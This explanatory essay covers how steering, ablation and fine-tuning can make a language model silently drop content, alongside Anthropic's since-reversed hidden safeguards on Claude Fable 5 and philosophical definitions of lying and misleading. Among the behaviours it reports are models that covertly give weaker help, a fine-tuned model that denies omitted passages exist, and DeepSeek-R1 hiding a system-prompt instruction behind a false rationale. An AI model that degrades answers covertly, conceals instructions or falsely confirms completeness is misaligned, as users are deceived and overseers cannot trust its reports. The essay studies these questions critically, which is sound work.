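# Silent Omissions Caused by Editing a Language Model's Internals, and Whether They Deceive

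## How an internal edit removes content from an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text a small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are built on these models, and the companies that run the assistants can control what they discuss in several ways. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, or write an instruction that the model receives before the user's question. They can also change the numbers that the model computes between the question and the reply. This last method, an internal edit, can remove one piece of content from an answer that otherwise reads as usual. A silent omission occurs when nothing in the answer or the interface shows the gap. The editor is the person or company that applies the edit.

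Internal edits became a public matter in June 2026, when Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 listed steering vectors, one kind of internal edit, among safeguards that users would not see. Willison (2026) quoted the policy, and Anthropic soon withdrew it. It is hard to judge whether an omission caused by such an edit deceives anyone, and who the deceiver would be, without knowing how the edit removes the content.

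An invented case makes the possibilities concrete. Someone asks an assistant what to know before taking a certain medicine. The unedited model lists four points: take it with food, stay under the daily limit, stop if a rash appears, and never combine it with a blood thinner, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. An editor then changes the model so as to suppress the fourth point. The user might get any of these:

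- Version A gives the first three points in fluent prose and stops.
- Version B gives the same three and adds that it has withheld some safety information.
- Version C refuses to answer.
- Version D gives the three points and, when the user asks "is that everything?", answers yes.

A and D are silent omissions, and B is a signalled one. C leaves out the most, all four points, but the user can see this and ask a pharmacist.

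### From text to activations to the next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses information from earlier tokens and adds its result to each list, so by the later layers the list for the question's last token contains some information about which medicine the question concerns and what kind of answer it calls for. These numbers are the model's activations, also called hidden states. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's list with every entry in its vocabulary to score each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

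A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. When a text involves the concept, the activations lie further along its direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that steering relies on it. To find a direction, researchers usually average the activations over texts that have the property, do the same for texts that lack it, and subtract one average from the other. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used sets of just 100 contrasting samples for properties such as topic and sentiment. But Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, points to evidence that concepts often don't vary along a straight line, which makes directions found by subtraction unreliable.

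### Steering and ablation

Write h for an activation and v for the direction of a concept. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the output towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. If v has length one, the formula is

h' = h − (h·v)v

where h·v, the dot product, measures how far h extends along v.

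In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers. The vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, stands for "dangerous drug interaction", and the activation after the third point about the medicine is h = (2, 1). Its extent along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = −3 gives (2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4), whose extent along v is −1. Ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose extent along v is 0.

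Suppose the toy model can next either begin the warning about blood thinners or end the answer. Let the score for the warning be a = h·v and the score for ending be b = h·(1.2, −0.9). The vector (1.2, −0.9) is at right angles to v, so neither edit changes b. The probability that the model begins the warning is e^a / (e^a + e^b).

| | Activation | Score for warning | Score for ending | Chance of warning |
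|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Ablated | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.5 | 18% |
| Steered, α = −3 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | 1.5 | 8% |

The score for ending never moves. Stopping after three points becomes the likely course only because the alternative has lost its support.

The two operations differ on inputs unrelated to the concept. An activation of (0.8, −0.6) has no component along v, so ablation leaves it unchanged, while steering with α = −3 moves it to (−1, −3). Uniform steering therefore disturbs answers that never contained the unwanted content. Both operations also rely on an assumption stated in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), that if a single direction governs a behaviour, adding it should induce the behaviour and ablating it should suppress it.

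### Features, weights and switches

An editor can also find many directions at once with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of features. Adding a few of these features together approximately rebuilds any given activation. The editor can set chosen features to zero and let the model continue from what remains. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) did this with features linked to ungrammatical sentences. It compared the result with an unedited run and with a run that zeroed the same number of random features, which tested whether deleting arbitrary features would have the same effect.

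The editor can also alter the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small addition to a layer's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. This method is closely related to steering. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many cases the additions they examined in the model Gemma 3 12B did little more than add one constant vector. In its general form, the addition can also have effects that depend on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as a sum of terms vᵢ(cᵢ·h), where cᵢ measures how well the input h matches some condition and vᵢ is the direction to push if it matches.

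An editor rarely wants to change every answer, so some methods steer the model only when a condition is met. The method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) uses two vectors, one for the behaviour and one for the context that should trigger it. It compares the activation with the context vector and, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity passes a set threshold. This check runs once, on the user's prompt, and if it passes, the steering applies to every token of the reply. Other designs run a separate classifier first. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), the system steers only if a classifier labels the input as about shutdown. It then tries up to five strengths and keeps the weakest one that changes the response enough. *GAPS* (2026), in its survey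 of the field, mentions another variant that scales the strength with the output of a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations.

With a switch of this kind, the medicine edit could act on questions about one drug and leave all others to the ordinary model. A tester who never asked about that drug would find nothing odd. Nor is there always a separate switch to look for. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that their program added on every input, and the model nonetheless showed the target behaviour only when a trigger was present. (The effect held on examples like those in training and generalised poorly beyond them.)

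### Why nothing marks the gap

Neither formula produces any words. After an ablation, the next layer receives (0.8, −0.6) like any other activation and has no copy of (2, 1) for comparison. Other tokens or directions may still carry the same information, in which case later layers can partly rebuild the concept and the warning may survive. If they don't, the model continues from the altered state and the three points already written, and the answer can end normally without the warning.

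The model would write the notice in version B only if tokens such as "I have left out" became likely, and subtracting a drug-interaction direction doesn't make them likely. An editor who wants version B has to add the notice separately, through a second intervention or a line that the interface prints. Version D needs no extra work. When the user asks whether that is everything, the edit is still running and the conversation contains three points that look complete, so "yes" is a natural continuation.

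An edit isn't always silent, though, and one along a direction for refusal gives version C, which is openly not silent. Heavy steering can also be noticeable. Braun and colleagues found that strengths beyond 2 in either direction made summaries worse, first with invented facts that suited the steering and then with repetitive strings of words. A user would notice the repetition, if not what was missing. At moderate strengths, the prose can stay coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 and obtained coherence scores of about 87 to 89 out of 100 from an AI judge. They had picked settings that kept coherence close to normal, so the scores show that someone who looks for a way to steer a model fluently can find one. *Steering Awareness* (2025) examines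 the separate question of whether a model can itself notice an added vector.

A written instruction to withhold something works differently, because the model can repeat it. Operators typically put such instructions in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation and that the model processes like any other. In February 2025 a user asked Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most disinformation on the platform X, and demanded to see its instructions. According to Al-Sibai, in *Get Grokked*, the reply included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and attributed it to an employee who had added it without asking for confirmation. If the employee had ablated a direction instead, Grok would have had no written instruction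 to repeat.

Clark observed the same contrast when comparing prompting with steering. Models prompted to pretend to be dishonest often prefaced their answers with remarks about the role, whereas steered models behaved that way "without announcing it". He gives examples but no count, and presents the observation as a clue to how steering works.

A model that can mention an instruction may not do so. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used a system prompt with an instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, discussed the instruction in that reasoning and noted that Lincoln would traditionally be in the top five. It then told the user that the selection was based on analytic criteria. So written instructions can also lead to version A, or to something worse.

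An instruction to avoid a concept and an ablation also affect the model's activations differently. An instruction such as "do not mention knives" puts the word "knives" in the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B avoided naming a forbidden concept, probes could still recover the concept from its activations, and more readily than when the concept had never come up. At the last token, though, this effect peaked in the first few layers and faded in deeper ones. Ablation edits the activations directly and removes everything along the chosen direction at the point where it is applied.

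### Refusal and "thought suppression"

Much of the early evidence that editing a model's internals can make it withhold more or less is about refusals. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) is a good example, and its measurements show how much this evidence differs from version A.

In the first half of their study, Cyberey and Evans used eight openly available chat and instruction models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families, with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters each. They gathered about 2,200 harmful and 2,200 harmless requests and gave each sampled request a refusal score between −1 and 1 by matching the opening tokens of the model's likely replies against stock phrases. A refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot" scored 1, a compliant opening scored −1, and a mixture of both scored 0. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for refused and accepted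 requests, with clearer cases weighted more heavily and undecided cases used as the neutral point.

Their edit combines the two formulas above. It removes an activation's component along the vector, measured from the neutral point, and then adds a multiple λ of a rescaled vector. At λ = 0, the edit only removes the component. Positive values of λ strengthen refusal, and negative values weaken it. A separate moderation model, WildGuard, estimated how likely each reply was to be a refusal.

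At λ = 1, the average refusal probability on a sample of harmless instructions rose from between 0.01 and 0.03 to at least 0.93 in six of the eight models, 0.69 in Yi 1.5 and 0.47 in Llama 2. Steering in the opposite direction reduced refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from between 0.66 and 0.97 to between 0.02 and 0.16. At λ = 0, which removes the refusal component, the models still refused about half the time, so ablation alone did not make them compliant.

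In the second half, Cyberey and Evans tested three smaller models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before the answer. The researchers gave them 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones, and 1,455 "sensitive" ones on subjects the Chinese Communist Party would probably object to. They counted refusal phrases, as well as replies in which the model closed the reasoning section without writing anything in it, which they call thought suppression.

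| Model | Refused, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 25% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| 7B | 32% | 75% | 5% | 2% |
| 32B | 44% | 75% | 3% | 2% |

The models skipped their reasoning in nearly every refusal of a sensitive prompt, but they also often skipped it without refusing. After subtracting the cases where they did both, the three models skipped the reasoning and gave an answer with no refusal phrase on about 35%, 44% and 33% of sensitive prompts. (The study's text gives this figure as more than 44%, slightly above what its table yields for any of the models.) In the examples that Cyberey and Evans print, such answers often follow the Chinese government's position.

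They then built a second vector by the same method, scoring each prompt by whether the model was about to start its reasoning or close it at once. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model along this vector made it skip the reasoning more often, and steering in the opposite direction made it reason. The model had originally declined to discuss the events at Tiananmen Square, but under the reverse steering it could list reasons why they are a taboo subject, using information it already had.

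The measures behind this evidence are poorly suited to finding silent omissions. String matching and WildGuard detect whether a reply is a refusal, and the other count records whether reasoning took place. None of them checks an answer against a list of facts it should contain. In the medicine case, the string matcher would flag version C but could well count version A as full compliance. The answers that skipped reasoning without refusing may include many silent omissions, but we can't tell from the percentages how many there are or what they left out.

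### From refusals to missing content

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) later ran into this limit in *Refusal Steering*. Matching phrases did not work on their newer models, which tended to deflect, recite an official line or leave information out, so they used an AI judge that counts all of these as refusals. In their main subject, an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, steering towards refusal raised the refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on other requests, and to as much as 72% with modest side effects elsewhere. When they pushed for 100%, the model also refused most ordinary requests. They write that choosing suitable training examples could determine whether the model refuses plainly, deflects or omits information. However, their rates do not separate the three, so the 72% could be mostly version C or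 include a good deal of version A.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also question whether refusal lies along a single direction, because their steering vector is spread over very many entries, and the ten largest make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. That does not quite follow, because a vector with many non-zero entries is still one direction, as the vector (0.6, 0.8) is.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers only explicit refusals. It excludes omission through selective framing on the ground that such omission does not map onto refusals.

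Braun and colleagues measured how strongly summaries focused on a chosen topic, which is closer to measuring missing content. In news summaries by a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the topic score was 0.14 with a neutral prompt. A prompt that discouraged the topic lowered the score to 0.13, while steering against the topic at strength −2 lowered it to 0.02. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering. A topic is broader than a single warning, and −2 is at the edge of the range where quality holds up, but this is direct evidence that steering can reduce a text's coverage of a subject it is supposed to cover.

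Herbster and colleagues tested whether a model discloses particular facts. In their honesty test, the system prompt states that the model made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as overlooking a security flaw in code, and the affected user then asks about it. A reference text records what the model must disclose, and leaving it out counts as dishonesty. Steering towards honesty raised disclosure under prompts with instructions to deflect, with scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100. Here the edit restored a fact that an instruction had suppressed, which is the reverse of the medicine case. Steering with a negative α along the same direction might suppress such facts, but these results don't show that it would.

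*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) describes the nearest match to version D. Russinovich fine-tuned models of 4 to 120 billion parameters to leave marked passages out of their summaries and to deny, when asked, that the passages existed. The missing content was in a document given to the model, whereas the drug interaction would come from the model's training.

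## The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse. One of these safeguards made the model's help less effective on certain requests, with no indication to the user. Anthropic announced the next evening that it would make this safeguard visible.

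### The launch post and the system card

Anthropic described the release in a launch post and a 319-page system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, would step in: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competing model). The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests instead, and Anthropic would tell the user every time. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

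The system card included a fourth area on page 13, covering requests "targeting frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison copied the main part of the original. The examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Fable would answer these requests itself instead of handing them to Opus, but the safeguards would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic wrote that, unlike the safeguards in the other three areas, these "will not be visible to the user".

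Two of the three methods, steering and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA), edit the model's internals. The third, prompt modification, changes the model's input instead, and a model could in principle repeat the changed text to a user, as Grok did.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. The first, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026), was its concern that Claude would speed up other developers who were building similarly risky systems, possibly without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The second was that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical safeguard would also hold back the developers most willing to break those terms. These reasons support restricting the help but don't explain why users shouldn't know about the restriction.

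Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is a poor guide to the effect on any one of those organisations, which could have been large. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguards would have affected about 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably use Claude far more than average, which would lower that share.

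### A general notice and no notice in the answer

Anthropic did disclose the safeguard in the system card. Anyone who read page 13 on 9 June could learn that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with some requests. What the reader could not learn was whether a particular answer was one of them. In the medicine example, this is like a line deep in the assistant's manual saying that it sometimes holds back safety information, followed by version A whenever it does. (Whether a general notice of that kind is enough is a separate question.)

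People who read only the launch post were in a worse position. The post omits the fourth area, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls "quite misleading". The essay points out that Anthropic had listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised to inform users of every fallback. Both statements could have been true as worded, since the hidden safeguard involved no fallback and may not have counted as one of those classifiers. But Anthropic also wrote in the post that it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", and it did not discuss this one, which was new. This goes further than an omission and is closer to version D, in which the assistant confirms that an incomplete list is complete, except that here the company made the statement itself, without editing any model.

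### The objections

Jonathon Ready, a software developer, was among the first to draw attention to the passage. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, explained the problem from the user's side. He runs a small travel app and had trained some of its components himself, including a reranker, a model that puts search results in order. If Claude gave him bad advice on such a component, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had come into play. He also doubted that the restriction would stay narrow, because ordinary companies now train and adapt models with techniques that only AI labs used a few years ago. (He gives the 0.03% as a share of developers, but Anthropic's estimate was a share of traffic.)

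Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in the Interconnects piece that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it did not also use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. The difference suggested to him that the fourth safeguard had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. He objected to a model that corrupts its replies to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

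Others objected at least as much to the restriction as to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects several of these reactions. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, who felt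 that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

The LessWrong essay separates these two complaints and adds a practical one about the secrecy. Anthropic's earlier safeguards had often flagged harmless requests, but users could see this and report it, which helped Anthropic make the classifiers more precise. Users couldn't report false alarms from a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic would have lost those reports and some of its incentive to fix the errors. It could also have widened the safeguard without outsiders noticing. Nor could users check the 0.03% figure, which was Anthropic's own estimate.

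According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026), critics also feared that the hidden restrictions would prevent academics from measuring Fable's abilities properly. A low score on a task related to model training could reflect either the model's limited ability or the safeguard's effect.

### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on the evening of Wednesday 10 June. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." A longer statement from the company's developer account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, gave a reason for the secrecy, which the original passage had not done. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. It said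 an invisible safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now said that users should be able to see which safeguards were in place, and why.

The restriction remained. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic also gave a national security reason for it. The United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode that advantage. Anthropic also warned Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. The visible safeguards were already sensitive. On that same Wednesday, they switched a journalist at Understanding AI from Fable to Opus for asking "What is protein?"

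The reversal met Lambert's main demand almost exactly. In a note of 11 June he wrote that it addressed a key concern but did not fully repair trust. Willison was glad the safeguards would no longer be hidden, but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. The reversal did not resolve Howard's complaint about unequal access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes the replacement. Requests about frontier model development now trigger a classifier, as requests in the other three categories do, and what happens next depends on how the person accesses the model.

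| Route to the model | What happens to a flagged request | Where the notice appears |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Opus answers | The app tells the user which model handled the request |
| API for developers, by default | The system blocks the request | The response gives a reason and a category |
| API, if the developer opts in to fallback | Another model, such as Opus, answers | The response data record the fallback |
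| Some other Claude interfaces | Opus answers, and the user can't change this | The session records an event |

A notice in one of these places may not reach the person who reads the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when people tested Fable through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log event rather than in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done which task. But without any notice, even an attentive user may miss the switch. One commenter on the LessWrong essay was moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine learning preprint, and said the work was good enough that they could tell only from the notice.

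The visible safeguards can also use the model's internals. For cybersecurity, a probe reads Claude's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. The probe doesn't change the activations, and the user finds out if the conversation is blocked.

Quiroz-Gutierrez and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* (2026) both blur the difference between the old system and the new one by describing the hidden version as silently sending requests to a less capable model. The original passage rules this out. Fable itself would have answered, in an altered state, which is why the case is relevant to internal edits. A secret switch to Opus would have given the user a weaker model that was working normally.

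The hidden version was in place for a few days at most. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to Fable, and Anthropic suspended the model for all customers to comply. The order reportedly followed warnings that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, so it had no evident connection with the hidden safeguards. Anthropic later restored access, but by then outsiders could no longer collect and study affected answers.

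### What the revised card preserves

Anthropic's changelog for the card lists four changes that concern this safeguard. Anthropic rewrote the description in Section 1.5, marked the welfare concerns in Section 7.6 as relating to the earlier version, and deleted the word "further" and a footnote from Section 2.4.3.1. According to the changelog, the footnote was about "the alignment properties of models with a prior version of these safeguards" and was no longer relevant. Anthropic does not quote the footnote there, and the passages that Willison, Ready and Lambert copied come from a different section.

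The missing footnote's location suggests why Anthropic wrote it. It was in Section 2.4.3.1, which assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because Mythos 5 probably lacks consistent goals to do so, and partly because the safeguards give other developers less reason to use Fable for such work. But a model that covertly gives those developers weaker help looks, from the outside, a lot like one that is undermining their research. The footnote may have explained how Anthropic's conclusions about the unmodified model applied to the modified one. If this guess is right, the missing text was among the most relevant in the card, because it gave Anthropic's own view of whether the edited model was still honest or well-behaved.

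Anthropic kept an account of the old safeguards in Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, where it calls them "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". That phrase could describe any of the three methods. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and instances of Mythos 5 running with them showed apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and through probes on the model's activations. It reports that the model showed no more apparent distress with the launched version than without safeguards.

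Anthropic gives no figures for this, and it reports on the model's distress but not on the reasoning failures that had produced it. The launched version might have caused fewer failures, or failures that the model did not react to. Visible struggling at least hints to users that something is wrong, and a safeguard that leaves the model's apparent mood unchanged removes that hint. Nothing in the section indicates that Anthropic had this effect in mind.

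The second welfare concern was that the safeguards might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documentation about the safeguards and interviewed them, both manually and automatically. Mythos 5 raised "various concerns" about how Anthropic was developing the safeguards. Anthropic believes it had resolved the central concerns by launch. It adds that Mythos 5 prefers the visible replacement, though the model still expresses some concerns about that too.

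The section does not list the concerns, so we cannot tell whether Mythos 5 objected to misleading users, to the changes to its own reasoning, or to something else. Its answers are also uncertain evidence of what it prefers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its self-reports and says that it repeatedly asked the company to verify them against its internal states. An interview with the documentation at hand is also very different from ordinary use. Section 7.6 does not make clear whether an instance of Fable answering a user had any information that a safeguard was acting on it.

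### What the answers lost

Anthropic has not said publicly which of the three methods it used at launch, or whether it combined them. If it used steering, it has not published the vector, the layers the vector acted on, its strength, or the examples used to derive it. Anthropic was certainly able to use steering, since the card also reports experiments that steered Mythos 5 against awareness of being graded. But those experiments had a different purpose, so we can't tell from them what the safeguard's vector would have removed.

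The biggest gap concerns how the safeguards change Fable's answers. Suppose an engineer asks why a training run across hundreds of machines keeps stalling, and the unedited model would list three possible causes, the second of them correct. A safeguard could remove the second cause and leave a fluent answer with the other two. It could keep all three but make the advice on each vaguer, or it could disrupt the model's reasoning so that it confidently picks the wrong cause. Only the first change is a silent omission like version A. The second makes the answer less useful and the third produces a false statement, but the phrase "limit effectiveness" covers all three.

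The reasoning failures in the early prototypes suggest that at least those versions damaged the quality of the model's thinking as well as removing selected facts. This is weak evidence about what users received, because Anthropic changed the safeguards before launch. The critics' word "sabotage" suggests the third possibility, and the LessWrong essay mentions a subtle bug inserted into code as one form a hidden failure could take. Neither Anthropic's description nor the critics' accounts establish that this happened.

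Anthropic's published benchmark scores don't show how the hidden safeguards change the answers they affect. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards, scored 80.3%, and Fable 5, which has them, scored 80%. But that test uses general programming problems, and Anthropic had said that the hidden safeguards would not affect the vast majority of coding work. A useful comparison would give both models the same questions about, say, pretraining pipelines, and check each pair of answers for missing facts and errors.

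Anthropic is best placed to make that comparison, because it requires 30-day retention of all traffic on these models and could have rerun affected requests without the safeguard. In its statement on the reversal, Anthropic promised notices only from that week onwards. An engineer who had asked Fable about a stalled training run on 9 June could not tell from the statement whether the safeguard had affected the answer.

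## Lying, misleading, concealing and withholding

Critics of Fable's hidden safeguard accused Anthropic of sabotage and of misleading the public. English has many other words for a case like this, and most people use them loosely. Philosophers who write about deception distinguish them more carefully but disagree about some of the boundaries, and a silent omission is near several of the disputed ones.

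Their definitions are about people, so it helps to put a person into the medicine example. Suppose a pharmacist gives the answers instead of a model, and leaves out the warning about blood thinners on purpose, knowing that it matters. As before, she stops after three points in version A, admits to holding something back in B, declines to answer in C, and in D assures the customer that the three points are everything. (With an edited model it is far less clear who has the pharmacist's knowledge and purpose, but that is a separate problem.)

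### Lying requires a statement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. On this definition, a person can't lie by saying nothing. The pharmacist in version A makes three statements and believes all of them, so she doesn't lie, however dangerous her omission is. In version D, her "yes" is also a statement, and she believes it to be false.

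Philosophers dispute most of the rest of this definition. A witness terrified of the defendant may give false testimony that he expects nobody to believe, and this still seems to be a lie. To cover such cases, some philosophers replace the intention to deceive with a requirement that the speaker vouch for the truth of what she says. This change does not affect the conclusion about version A. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that all reasonable definitions share one requirement, an insincere statement.

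A few writers don't think lying requires a statement. Paul Ekman counts withholding information with the intent to deceive as lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes lying the same as intentional deception. We would also have no word for what the pharmacist does in D but not in A.

Silence can be a statement if people have agreed on what it means. In a Californian case from 1987, a prospective juror named Eric Meza stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court put questions to the group. The court treated this as answering no and found him guilty of perjury. *Lying by Omission* (Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues, 2021) describes a more deliberate arrangement called a warrant canary. An internet company announces every day that it has received no secret government order for its users' data, and stops when it receives one. Anyone who follows the announcements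 then learns about the order from the missing one. *Lying and omissions* (Fallis, 2018) also allows that silence may be a lie where people can take it as a communication.

An AI company could unintentionally set up a convention like this by promising a notice every time it removes something from an answer. An answer without a notice would then imply that nothing is missing. Version A, which is otherwise only three true statements, would come close to a lie under such a promise.

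### Saul's line between lying and misleading

*The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (Viebahn, 2021) retells the usual example, which comes from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. A dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died. If the doctor answers "He's fine", she lies. If she answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", she misleads the woman without lying, although the woman will probably form the same false belief.

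For Saul, the difference depends on what the doctor said rather than what she suggested. Context affects the meaning of almost any sentence, so Saul needs a test for how much of it to count. She counts something supplied by the context as part of what a speaker says only if the sentence would be neither true nor false without it. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber, 2019) gives two examples. A child whose parents ask about his homework replies "I've finished". That is incomplete until we know what he has finished, so he has said that his homework is done. A woman who wants people to think she grew up an orphan tells them that her parents went to the top of their high-rise and jumped, when in fact they jumped on a trampoline. Her sentence is complete without any mention of what they jumped off, so she has misled her listeners without lying.

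The same test separates A from D. In D, the pharmacist's "yes" is true or false only as an answer to the customer's question, so she has said that the three points are everything, and she has lied. In A, "take it with food" and the other two points are complete statements on their own. If the customer concludes that there is nothing else to know, that is his own inference, and the answer is at most misleading. A small change in wording can make such an answer a lie, as it would if the pharmacist in A had begun with "here is everything you need to know".

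Viebahn describes a second test, which several philosophers use. The test is whether a speaker accused of lying can deny it without contradicting herself. The pharmacist can reply in A, but not in D, that she never claimed the list was complete. If the customer instead accuses her of trying to deceive him, this reply doesn't help her in either version.

Viebahn considers definitions like Saul's too narrow. A gardener with a terrible crop who says she has tomatoes coming out of her ears seems to be lying, even though nobody takes her words literally. He would define lying by the commitment a speaker takes on. This definition makes no difference here, since in D the pharmacist commits herself to the list being complete, and in A she can still deny having done so.

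Viebahn also notes that misleading, unlike lying, need not be intentional, and that even a piece of evidence can mislead. So "misleading" is the easiest of these words to apply to an edited model, because to show that an answer is misleading in this sense, we need to know only what it leads readers to believe, not whether anyone intended it.

### Deceiving someone and keeping them ignorant

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Even a true statement or silence can deceive. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the other person actually form the false belief. If the customer in D already knows about blood thinners and doesn't believe the pharmacist's "yes", the pharmacist has lied to him but hasn't deceived him.

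Some philosophers add that the false belief must rest on evidence that the deceiver produced. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain. On this view, that is not deception, but it would be if Ben came to believe in them by reading a book of fake evidence that Andrew wrote. An internal edit can meet this condition because the editor operates on the model, and the reader forms a belief from its answer in the normal way.

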